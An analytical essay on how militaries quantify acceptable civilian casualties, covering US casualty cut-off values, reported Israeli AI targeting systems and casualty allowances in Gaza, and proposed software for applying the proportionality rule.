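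Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, gave Defense Daily a different account of what the numbers were for. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, he was working on the operation in which a Predator drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. The general in charge wanted to strike. A military lawyer in Florida refused because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were bodyguards rather than civilians, and Omar drove away. A few months later, the US command for the region held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. Gersten gave the example that if the limit were six and four possible civilians were present, the general could go ahead and the lawyers could be told to "stand down".

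If Gersten is right, the casualty cut-off value was partly a permission from the beginning, meant to end debate about strikes with expected casualties below the limit as well as to prompt debate about those above it.

The published values vary widely. The limit was 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Gersten gave no general figure for Afghanistan, but said the value would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander. The value was also zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. Defense Daily dates the end of this policy to late 2016, but Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported a loosening in April of that year, so the change probably came in stages. In 2015 and 2016 Gersten, by then a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, sometimes asked for authority to go up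 to 15.

Even a cut-off value of zero did not rule out civilian deaths. Military Times explained it as meaning that forces could hit a target with no chance of killing civilians, but an estimate of zero only means that no civilians were counted on the worksheet, which leaves out people walking down the street.

The casualty formula has no term for military advantage, so planners accounted for it by giving important targets a higher cut-off, as the figures for bin Laden and the low-level commander show. These cut-offs are a very coarse version of the exchange rate that a commander would have had to write down under the Denver method, with a few steps instead of a continuous scale.

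The US appears to have given up cut-off values. A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that the military stopped using them in 2018 and took them out of its doctrine because it "did not find them to be either effective or useful". When Lloyd Austin was defense secretary, officials and campaigners discussed whether to bring back the values or something similar, but there has been no public sign of their return. The current instruction is classified, so it is hard to rule out a limit under another name in some operations.

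### One forecast and three honest numbers

A cut-off value can only be compared with a single number, so someone has to choose how to reduce a forecast to one. Suppose the cut-off is 5 and a workshop stands next to the target. There is an 80% chance that the workshop will be empty at the time of the strike and a 20% chance that it will hold ten people, all of whom would die.

| Summary of the forecast | Deaths | Result with a cut-off of 5 |
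|---|---|---|
| Mean (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10) | 2 | The local commander may approve |
| Median | 0 | The local commander may approve |
| Plausible worst case | 10 | The decision goes to a higher authority |

All three numbers are correct. More surveillance might change the 80% and the 20%, but it can't determine which number to show on the screen, because that depends on which mistake is worse.

To see this, suppose that the designer wants to report the number with the lowest average cost of error. Let each death that the report misses cost U, and each death that it forecasts but that does not happen cost V. If the system reports a number n between 0 and 10, the average cost is

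0.2 × U × (10 − n) + 0.8 × V × n.

Raising n by one lowers the expected penalty for underestimating by 0.2U and raises the expected penalty for overestimating by 0.8V. The best report is therefore 10 if U is more than four times V, and 0 if it is less. A designer who thinks overlooking a death is five times as bad as forecasting one too many should show the commander a 10, while one who thinks it is three times as bad should show a 0. The mean of 2 is the best report for someone who penalises errors by their square, regardless of direction. This is the inductive risk problem, but it arises here even after everyone has agreed on the probabilities. Jeffrey's advice to report only the probabilities would solve it, but a rule that compares an estimate with a cut-off value requires a single number.

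The law does not specify which summary to use either. It refers to harm that an attack "may be expected to cause", but there is little reason to think the drafters meant "expected" in the statistical sense, which would be the mean. The mean does have one practical advantage, which is that it can be added across strikes. Fifty strikes like this one would kill about 100 people, but their medians add up to zero. Someone planning a campaign should therefore use means, though someone approving a single strike might reasonably care more about the one-in-five chance of killing ten people.

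The American method produces something different from all three. Its worksheet has no column for the probability that anyone is in the building. The population table uses what the Joint Chiefs call "standard maximum" densities for each kind of building, and the analyst rounds the total up. Both practices raise the estimate, but excluding passers-by and secondary explosions lowers it. An estimate of 4 may be close to the worst case for one building and far below it for another. Such an estimate is hard to check because it is not obvious what it would mean for it to be accurate.

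A decision-support system could do better by showing the 80% and the 20% without the summary. If headquarters still wanted an automatic trigger, it could set the cut-off as a probability, for example by requiring higher approval for any strike with more than a 5% chance of killing more than five people. The strike beside the workshop would then need that approval. Both thresholds are value choices, but headquarters would have made them knowingly. If the system used a single number, a programmer might make the choice without noticing.

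### Whether numbers restrain commanders or excuse them

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, legal scholar Dorsey (2025) criticizes the cut-off value as one example of a long-running trend in which armies translate legal and ethical judgments into numerical thresholds and statistical models. The trend predates AI. In Vietnam, US forces scored villages for how well the government controlled them, using subjective reports that people could manipulate. Dorsey argues that AI systems continue this trend and may make it worse, because they work so quickly and on so many targets. She fears that commanders will come to treat proportionality as a computation, and that humanitarian concerns will lose out to factors that have been quantified.

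The legal scholars Markus Gunneflo and Gregor Noll trace the problem to cost-benefit reasoning, which treats a strike as an optimisation problem that trades civilian harm against military advantage. They also think decision support differs from earlier military technology because it becomes part of the commander's reasoning, as when software labels a strike "low". A more accurate bomb changes how many people a strike will kill, but the commander still reasons about the new facts in the old way.

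The second point seems stronger than the first, at least for the American method. Optimisation would be a fair description of the Denver formula, but a cut-off value does not optimise anything. The flaw is instead that the casualty worksheet leaves out military advantage, so four deaths count as "low" under a cut-off of 5 whether the strike destroys a missile battery or a parked motorcycle, even though killing four people to destroy a motorcycle would plainly be disproportionate.

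In principle, the commander still has to ask whether the four deaths are excessive. The Joint Chiefs insist that their method is only one input to a decision and does not alter anyone's obligations under the law of war. But in discussing Level 5, they restate the fifth question as whether the decision has to go up a level, and leave out whether the harm would be excessive. They give the full proportionality rule a few paragraphs later, so the omission shouldn't be given too much weight, but a busy officer could make the same one. People also tend to anchor on the first number they are given.

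Another worry is that a commander with a limit of 5 casualties and a forecast of 3 has no reason to look for a way to reduce the 3 to 0, although Article 57 requires feasible precautions whatever the limit is. This worry applies less to the American system, where analysts had to try other weapons and fuzes before they estimated casualties. It applies more to an army that sets a limit without requiring such steps, and it matters most when the limit is high, as it reportedly was for some Israeli strikes in Gaza.

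Some critics went further and called the cut-off value a war crime. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, replies that this charge fails because of the state of mind the Rome Statute requires for a conviction. That seems right, since a rule about who must approve a strike does not show that anyone intended to attack civilians. But Graham's reply does not address Dorsey's concern, which is how numbers affect officers who are trying to obey the law.

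The main reply to Dorsey is that removing the number may not make commanders think harder about civilians, and may well make them think about civilians less. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, told Defense Daily that cut-off values forced a conversation, before a campaign began, about which casualties were acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, said that air forces are too far removed from the people below them to do without such a check. Both worked for organisations that criticise armies for killing civilians, and both regretted the loss of the number.

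Woods also said there was strong evidence that lower cut-off values led to better outcomes for civilians. This is plausible, but the comparison is difficult because the US loosened its rules as the fighting moved into large cities such as Mosul, where more civilians would probably have died under any rules. A fair test would compare similar strikes under different limits, and the article cites no such study.

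David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that the zero limit backfired. He said it went far beyond what the law requires and, by slowing the campaign, gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Deaths caused by such a delay would be real, but the casualty worksheet leaves them out, as it does deaths from a power cut. They are also easy to assert, and a commander who could weigh the unmeasured benefits of a shorter war against any forecast of civilian casualties would rarely have to refuse a strike.

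Gersten's account is the most telling evidence on whether the cut-off sent decisions upward. When he needed a higher value, he would call Austin, then head of Central Command, sometimes in the middle of the night. Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to do what he saw best. Gersten approved of this, since he thought the commander on the spot should judge proportionality. But it meant that Austin provided little review of the requests he received. Officers may still have dropped doubtful strikes rather than wake a four-star general, and nobody counted the calls they did not make, so Gersten's account doesn't quite prove that the limit was useless.

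The Pentagon has not kept the records that could settle some of this. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter who now advises the Dutch organisation PAX, told Defense Daily that the military never checks its forecasts against actual deaths, because it stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. He recalled that the casualty forecasts for Iraq in 2003 were biased because they relied on old census figures. He thought the cut-off value served little purpose because nobody could trust the estimates being compared with it. The Pentagon replied that it was generally impractical to isolate the effect of one estimating tool on civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who had studied the subject for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said that predicted and actual harm were known to differ.

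If collateral damage estimates are too high, as Defense Daily noted in another article, correcting them would let commanders carry out strikes that they now avoid needlessly. If the estimates are too low, strikes that look acceptable are killing more people than expected.

Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* reasonably points out that critics dwell on operations that went wrong and neglect those in which precautions worked. But the official record is also biased. McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, cite a military review which found that 58% of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017 came to its attention through outside reports. If the military had checked its forecasts using only its own sensors, it would have missed more than half of the casualties it eventually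 acknowledged, and its estimating method would have looked much more accurate than it was. McNerney and colleagues recommended that the military store data on civilian harm better and use ranges instead of single figures when it assesses casualties after a strike.

Garlasco had hoped that a wider programme of civilian harm mitigation, with better planning before strikes and proper investigations after them, would protect civilians in ways the cut-off value could not. But Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 and also lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force. The Pentagon's centre for civilian protection shrank from 40 staff to nine that year, according to an internal report described by Turse (2026) in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought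 in AI Assessments*. The centre has also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and is developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

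## Israel's target lists and civilian casualty allowances in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers say their army fixed how many civilians they could kill in Gaza along with a target of a given rank, and that they needed no special permission within that allowance. By their account, the number determined whether a strike could go ahead, whereas the American casualty cut-off value officially determined only who had to approve it. Software supplied the names of the targets. If the officers are right, people rarely judged whether a strike was proportionate, and no machine did. The Israeli military denies this.

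### The officers' testimony

The fullest account is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister publication Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous intelligence officers who had used AI to produce targets in the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023.

They described a system called Lavender, which rates almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. It learns the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looks for them in surveillance data on most of the territory's 2.3 million people. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of what such a system might look for, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

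Lavender lists people, while an older system, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), lists buildings that militants may be using. The Gospel reportedly does this "almost automatically", according to The Conversation. A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" follows listed people and alerts an officer when they enter their family homes.

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed only senior commanders at home, and someone had to build a case against each of them. After 7 October it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, although it did not know who most of the junior members were. It used Lavender to identify them, and at its peak the system marked about 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found the system 90% accurate. The army then let officers adopt its lists without looking at the intelligence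 behind them. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women.

The officers gave these figures for how many civilians they could kill in one strike.

| Target | Reported allowance |
|---|---|
| Junior militant, before the war | 0 |
| Junior militant, first weeks of the war | 15 or 20, depending on the officer; at one point 5 |
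| Commander of the Shuja'iya Battalion, December 2023 | More than 100 |
| Commander of the Central Gaza Brigade, October 2023 | About 300 |

B. said that the drop to five made it "really difficult for us to attack", because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. The army later raised the number again. This is some of the better evidence that a low limit restrains an air force while the limit applies.

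The testimony is not fully consistent about timing. Another officer told Abraham that the army bombed junior militants in large numbers only in the first week or two, and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the blanket approval of Lavender's lists came about two weeks in. If so, many of the strikes happened before officers could adopt the lists without checking them. A third officer said the tracking systems included everyone on Lavender's list only some weeks later. The account of how the method worked is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how many people died because of it.

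### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). The IDF said that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack, and that the army uses no AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It also said that analysts must verify each target independently, and that its procedures require commanders to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually, not "categorically".

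*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, last updated 19 October 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. Habsora suggests objects for an analyst to research. The analyst examines the basis for each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer approves the target. An operational commander, who is neither an analyst nor an intelligence officer, then decides whether to strike. Israeli lawyers who defend the process add that legal advisers review targets at the later stages.

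The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's data science centre. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his unit ranked the results and set the threshold for attack. He also stressed that humans make the decisions.

The rest of the dispute is harder to judge, partly because the IDF mostly describe what their procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. The procedures could require care even if an officer spent only 20 seconds on each name. The claim of individual assessment might also be true in a limited sense, since B. said that permission to bomb depended on "an examination of collateral damage", so once the early restrictions were in place, somebody was supposed to estimate the harm in each case. But the officers say nobody assessed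 the military advantage in each case, and without that assessment there was nothing to weigh the harm against.

### What emerged later

In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of targets when doing so risked killing up to 20 civilians (Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024) gives a summary). The newspaper spoke to more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who helped choose or vet targets, according to Country News. That is far more sources than the six officers who gave the same figure. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules changed after 7 October, but said its methods remained lawful.

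Commanders also set a daily limit of 500 endangered civilians, according to Common Dreams' account of the Times report. A limit per strike does not cap total deaths. An allowance of 20 for each of 37,000 targets would permit 740,000 deaths, nearly a third of Gaza's population.

The casualty records are consistent with loose rules. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites the monitoring group Airwars, which counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. Abraham later reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 militants as killed by May 2025, which implied that at least 83% of the dead were civilians. That is roughly five civilians for every militant, compared with the one or two that Israeli officials had generally claimed.

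The 83% figure depends on the overall death toll and on the database being nearly complete, since any militant missing from it would count as a civilian. The BESA Center (2026), an Israeli research institute, argues that Gaza's health ministry manipulated its data, distorting the age and sex of the dead. The figure also covers the whole campaign, including the ground fighting, so it cannot show how often officers used the allowance for junior militants or how close they came to its limit.

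### From a score to a strike

On the officers' account, a strike on a junior militant came about in the following steps.

1. Commanders decided that every member of the armed wings was a target.
2. Lavender rated the residents of Gaza.
3. Officers chose the rating above which a resident became a target.
4. An officer checked that the target was a man.
5. "Where's Daddy?" signalled that he had entered his home.
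6. Officers, with the help of software, estimated how many civilians were inside.
7. They compared the estimate with the allowance for his rank and, if it was low enough, bombed the house.

The last five steps amount to a simple rule. Strike if

rating ≥ threshold, and target is male, and target is at home, and expected civilian deaths ≤ allowance.

Like the American worksheet, the rule leaves out what killing a particular man would achieve. It uses his rank instead, and the officers said the allowance for junior militants was the same regardless of age or military importance. People decided how many civilian deaths to accept for killing a junior militant once, for the whole class, before they knew who was in it.

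Judging a class as a whole has some merit. A fixed number sets the same limit for similar cases, which tired people in a target room may not do. B. told Abraham that he trusted statistics far more than he trusted a soldier who had just lost a friend. Armies also need rules that junior officers can apply quickly, and a single allowance would be a fair approximation if every member of a class had about the same military value.

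But junior militants differ greatly in military value. Suppose, for illustration, that a reasonable military commander would accept up to eight civilian deaths to kill the leader of a rocket crew, and none to kill a part-time guard. An allowance of four would then permit a disproportionate strike on any guard who lived with one to four civilians, and forbid proportionate strikes on crew leaders that would kill five to eight civilians. To rule out every disproportionate strike, the allowance would have to be set for the least valuable member of the class, which here means zero.

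A defence of Israeli targeting by JINSA, an American think tank, supports this objection. It correctly points out that an enemy's value varies substantially with his function. This helps to justify a higher allowance for a brigade commander, but it is also a reason not to set a single allowance for everyone in the lowest ranks. An officer who took part in the bombing called some of these low-ranking targets "garbage targets".

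The allowance also takes no account of timing, which affects how many civilians are in the house. In the invented case of the radio relay, the commander could spare the family by waiting until they went out. "Where's Daddy?", by contrast, reportedly sent its alert when the target had joined his family. The officers said this was because men are easier to find at home. The alert is about as factual as an output can be, but building the operation around it raised the expected harm of nearly every strike. As long as the family was small enough, officers had no reason under the allowance to look for a safer moment.

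The choice of weapon made this worse. Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save the more expensive guided ones, and these bombs usually brought down the whole house. The IDF replies that such bombs are standard in developed militaries, that aircraft systems calculate the release point precisely, and that the clear majority of the munitions it used were guided.

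### What a wrong name does to the balance

A 10% error rate affects both the military advantage and the civilian harm in the proportionality judgment. If Lavender lists a civilian by mistake, killing him brings no military advantage and adds a civilian death. Any relatives killed with him are also civilian deaths with no military advantage to justify them.

Let p be the share of listed men who really are militants, and n the number of other people who die in each strike, all of them civilians. An average strike then kills p militants and n + (1 − p) civilians, so the number of civilians killed for each militant is

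(n + 1 − p) / p.

The table shows the result for 1,000 strikes that each kill the listed man and five other people.

| Share of names that are correct | Militants killed | Civilians killed | Civilians per militant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 900 | 5,100 | 5.7 |
| 70% | 700 | 5,300 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 500 | 5,500 | 11.0 |

If an army bombs 1,000 people on a list that is 90% accurate, and each strike also kills five civilian bystanders, the errors add only 100 civilian deaths, but 600 people die in strikes that kill no militant. To stay within an average of K civilians killed per militant, the army would have to reduce its allowance for bystander deaths per strike to p(K + 1) − 1, where p is the list's accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the allowance is about 18 for K = 20. For K = 0 it is below zero, so the army could not bomb anyone on the list, even a man who was alone.

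If the 90% figure is right, errors in the list affect the death toll less than the allowance does. Cutting the allowance from 20 to 5 would save far more people than making the list perfect. But there are several reasons to doubt the 90% figure.

According to Abraham, the staff checked a sample to see whether Lavender had correctly identified people's affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. Police officers and civil defence workers could be affiliated with Hamas without being lawful targets. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data.

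B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold. Names just below the old threshold are less likely to be correct than those above it, so the 90% accuracy figure no longer applies when the threshold falls. For example, if a list of 20,000 names is 90% correct and a lower threshold adds 10,000 names that are 50% correct, the longer list is only about 77% correct. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the defence institute RUSI, found no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

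Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, distinguishes classification, deciding whether a person is a militant, from identification, deciding whether the person at a given place is the one on the list. A soldier who meets an armed man only has to classify him, but a strike on someone listed in advance requires both steps. If each is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the strike hits a real militant only 81% of the time. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, which is an identification error in Wolf's terms. Sometimes the target was not in the house, and the bomb killed only his family.

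Lawyers usually settle whether someone is a target before they consider proportionality. That order makes sense for a single well-researched case, but in a system that handles thousands of names it can leave errors out of the calculation. Once a man is on the list, the officer treats him as certainly a militant and counts only his family against the civilian casualty allowance. Nobody counts the men expected to be on the list by mistake, who make up one in ten by the army's own figures.

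Wolf argues that the duty to verify targets covers every stage, including how the army defines a lawful target, which features it looks for and how it locates people. Otherwise an army could classify targets carefully and still attack the wrong people because it identified them carelessly. He uses +972's report to show which precautions would be possible, without assuming that the report is accurate. The duty extends only to what is feasible, and Wolf accepts that armies may consider military disadvantages when deciding this, such as the targets they would miss if they demanded more certainty or spent more time on each name.

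Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. If 100 analysts worked 60-hour weeks, they could spend an hour on each name and finish in just over six weeks. That is a substantial amount of work during a war, but a large intelligence service could do it, and the army could have bombed the targets it had checked while it checked the rest. One officer told Abraham that a junior militant was not worth the time. Saving analysts' time in this way may be sound, but it is difficult to see how killing a man too unimportant to research for an hour could justify killing 15 or 20 civilians.

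### Whether the machine stayed with the facts

Lavender's rating is a factual input, like the 30% chance that the family is asleep below the relay. It may be badly wrong, but it concerns something true or false about a person. Nobody reports that Lavender was used to judge whether a strike was excessive.

Unlike the rating, the list depended on a threshold, which always reflects a view about which errors are worse. Officers reportedly lowered it because their superiors were shouting for more targets. A man with a rating of 70 could therefore go from civilian to target in a day without having done anything new. Officers also said they had to treat the output more or less as an order, so the system was recommending whom to attack, whatever its designers intended. Drawing on the Israeli case, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that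 such tools can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

Still, these are judgments about who is a target. The machine supplied only facts for judging proportionality, and that made little difference. A rule that AI may supply only facts would have allowed the ratings and the alerts and left the army free to set an allowance of 20 civilian deaths. So barring AI from judging proportionality does not ensure that a person judges it. The rule protects civilians only if somebody also has a duty to judge each strike and enough time to do it.

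The list and the allowance each made the other more dangerous, so AI was not a bystander, even though people chose the allowances and an army could apply a bad one to a handwritten list. When the army had a few dozen senior commanders to consider, it could judge each strike. With tens of thousands of names, it could not do so at the speed it wanted, and the allowance let it strike without judging each case. McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026), in *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a study for the Norwegian Refugee Council, conclude more generally that AI produces targets faster than people can validate them. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI also made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

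A better estimate of the number of people in each house would not have solved this either, because officers would only have applied the allowance of 20 more accurately. The estimates did need improving, though. Human Rights Watch found in *Gaza* (2024) that four of the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, including one that estimates how many civilians are in an area before an attack.

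Critics make two distinct complaints about the allowances. Mark Lattimer, who directs a civilian rights organisation, makes the first, which is about how high the number was. In *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza* (Lattimer, 2023), he examined an October 2023 strike on the Jabalia refugee camp and concluded that Israel's tolerance for civilian deaths was several times that of the United States in its war against Islamic State. At the time, others urged caution because nobody had seriously investigated on the ground, and a strike on one commander is weak evidence of the rules for junior militants. But the allowances that officers later described support his conclusion.

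The other complaint is that nobody judged individual cases. It would apply even to an allowance of two deaths, since two may be excessive if the target is a part-time guard. Although the first complaint bears more on how many people are killed, this one matters more in deciding what to ask of AI, because even a system with a low, well-chosen allowance would let officers skip the judgment that the law requires.

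Some lawyers consider the system itself unlawful. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, starts from an analysis that found that Lavender violated the law of war. That conclusion depends on how Lavender was reportedly used. The same ratings would be much easier to defend if analysts then spent a day on each name, which is roughly what the IDF say happens.

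The IDF and their critics are closer on the law than they appear. The IDF hold that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, and that commanders must judge the proportionality of each strike on what they knew beforehand. Bombing a house because the family numbered fewer than 20 would therefore breach the IDF's own rules. The two sides still dispute whether officers did this, and how often. The strike files, which the IDF hold, would probably show this.

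## Software designed to apply the proportionality rule itself

According to the Israeli officers, nobody weighed what each strike on a junior militant would achieve. Software could in principle do that weighing. A few researchers have designed programs that compare a strike's harm with its advantage and return a verdict. Several lawyers think a weapon could lawfully apply the proportionality rule if people fixed its limits beforehand. The best argument for such designs is that otherwise nobody may judge proportionality at all. When an officer spends 20 seconds on a name, a program that tests every strike for excessive harm might stop some that nobody else would have questioned. Even Dorsey, who fears that commanders will come to treat proportionality as a computation, acknowledges in a policy note for the Dutch think tank HCSS (2025) that AI tools can sometimes help prevent violations.

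Human judges of proportionality also have an interest in the outcome. Zając, a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, notes (2023) that the law leaves the judgment to commanders, who want their attacks to succeed and tend to value their own troops above foreign civilians. A program has no comrades to protect, though the people who configure it do. An army can also order a robot to hold its fire until the enemy shoots.

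### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed this case in his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He proposed an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It would sit between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out, and it could block an attack but not start one.

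The governor first tests the proposed attack against constraints that programmers drew from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Some are prohibitions, such as a ban on firing into a cemetery, and violating even one blocks the attack. The default is to hold fire, so an order must also call for the attack. The governor then searches the available weapons, aiming points and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with little civilian harm. It estimates that harm and compares it with the maximum permitted for a target of that importance. If every combination exceeds the maximum, the weapon stays locked.

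In one simulation, Arkin and his colleagues recreated a 2006 incident in which an American drone filmed a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. American forces held their fire because the fighters were in a cemetery, and the simulated governor did the same. But a ban on attacking cemeteries is a yes-or-no rule, so the simulation didn't test whether the governor could weigh harm against advantage.

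Arkin did the weighing with a grid that matches levels of military importance to levels of acceptable harm. Zając thinks it has the same weakness as a simpler grid by the lawyer J.D. Wright, which grades both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. Somebody still has to decide what "moderate" means, so the grid only replaces the vague word "excessive" with headings that are also vague.

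The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) says that weapons with built-in constraints could behave acceptably in many conditions, but that proportionality is fundamentally difficult to turn into a constraint. It also covers model checking, in which engineers build a mathematical model of a system and its surroundings and verify what the system could do. Researchers have used this technique to confirm that an autonomous aircraft would choose plans that broke no ethical rules, or as few as possible. Model checking could prove that a governor never fires when its estimate exceeds the limit, but not that the estimate is accurate or the limit acceptable.

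*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) constructs variations on the trolley problem in which a device provably cannot meet the standards set for it. Some of these variations involve contradictory goals, which a person couldn't satisfy either. These proofs count against promises of perfect compliance, but they don't show that a machine would do worse than a commander.

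Because the governor can only block attacks, its mistakes should in theory lead to missed targets rather than deaths. But officers who know that it blocks excessive strikes may take an unlocked weapon as a sign that somebody has approved the strike.

### The model of Zurek, Kwik and van Engers

*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) describes a more detailed design for software that could control a weapon or serve a commander as a "proportionality adviser". The software would use machine learning to recognise objects and predict results, but it would apply the legal tests using explicit rules, so that investigators could later see which tests an attack had passed.

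The software takes in intelligence about the situation and lists the possible attacks, each a combination of target, weapon and method of delivery. It discards those aimed at unlawful targets. For the rest, it predicts the possible results and their probabilities, and scores each result for military advantage and civilian welfare. It then multiplies each score by the result's probability and adds up the products to get each attack's expected advantage and expected harm.

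A formula can calculate the scores from factors such as the type of weapon and the number of civilians. Alternatively, people can score a sample of results by hand, and a learning algorithm can predict the scores they would give to new results. The commander sets the goals of the operation as minimum scores that an attack must reach.

An earlier version by the same researchers has the clearest statement of the proportionality test. For Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, an attack is legal if

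expected harm ÷ expected advantage ≤ p,

where p is the ratio above which harm becomes excessive. Neither version names anyone who would set p, although the whole meaning of "excessive" depends on it.

The house with the radio relay shows how the test works. Suppose people have scored results from 0 to 10. Destroying the relay at 2 a.m. scores 8 for advantage, and destroying it at 10 a.m. scores 5, because it will have helped guide more rockets by then. Killing the family and wrecking their house scores 10 for harm, while wrecking the empty house scores 1. The family has a 30% chance of being home at 2 a.m., so the expected harm of a bomb then is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. A small missile would do less damage but might fail to destroy the relay.

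| Attack | Advantage | Harm | Harm ÷ advantage | Verdict if p = 0.3 | Verdict if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb at 2 a.m. | 8 | 3.7 | 0.46 | Illegal | Legal |
| Small missile at 2 a.m. | 6 | 1.5 | 0.25 | Legal | Legal |
| Bomb at 10 a.m. | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | Legal | Legal |

As in Denver, choosing the scales is part of the weighing. If the scorers had rated harm from 0 to 20 instead, every ratio would double, and a p of 0.5 would be as strict as 0.25 is here.

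Zurek and colleagues say the main difficulty lies in the scoring, not the balancing, and call the scoring the most controversial element of their approach. A commander could score each attack personally, or the software could do it under the "indirect" influence of the people who supplied the examples. They leave open whether the second arrangement counts as human control.

They also point out that commanders could not explain in detail how they weigh these factors. An officer who bombs a hotel where the enemy's high command is meeting could not say how much each injured waiter counted. The comparison is fair, but a court can question the officer about that hotel, while the people who scored the examples never considered it.

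Writing the rule as formulas makes mistakes easier to find, and the model seems to contain two. The first is in a separate test for minimising harm, which an attack passes only if it has the lowest ratio of harm to advantage on the list. In the example, only the bomb at 10 a.m. passes. If the commander requires an advantage of at least 6, because the rockets have to stop before morning, that bomb fails the requirement, and the missile fails the minimisation test because the bomb has a lower ratio. The software would report that no lawful attack meets the goal, even though the missile does. Applying the commander's requirement first would fix this. The second mistake is in the 2023 version, whose printed proportionality formula seems to be reversed, so that an attack becomes harder to justify as its military advantage grows. Neither mistake undermines the general idea, but in a working system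 each would affect every strike until someone noticed.

The model also leaves out results that have no "reasonable chance" of happening, so someone has to choose a numerical cut-off. With a cut-off of 1%, the software would ignore a 0.5% chance of an explosion that kills 500 people, even though that chance adds 2.5 expected deaths, more than the expected toll at the house with the relay.

The designers have begun testing their software. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) reports an experimental verification of a formal model, and Kwik and colleagues propose checking whether the predictions are accurate and the rules are legally sound. Such tests could show whether the software applies p correctly, but not whether p should be 0.3 or 0.5, because there is no agreed set of correct verdicts to test against.

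A fixed p also sets a sharper cutoff than people believe in. Zając remarks that we would think someone insane if they found it acceptable to make seven families homeless, but not eight, to save one life. Speed limits are just as arbitrary at the margin, but drivers know they are conventions, while the word "legal" on a screen looks like a finding. The model would be less misleading if it gave no verdict in a wide band around p and left those cases to the commander.

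### Limits that people set in advance

Lawyers who defend autonomous weapons have mostly preferred that the machine not assess military advantage. In their 2013 article "Out of the Loop", Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher doubted that machines would soon be able to do it well. They suggested that people could set a conservative maximum level of collateral damage for each type of target and adjust it as the battle changed. The machine would estimate the harm and hold its fire if the estimate exceeded the maximum. In 2014, Marco Sassóli, a professor of international law in Geneva, also thought that people might develop criteria for a machine to apply. But he stressed that a target's value depends on the commander's plans and on how the fighting is going, so the machine would need constant updates about both.

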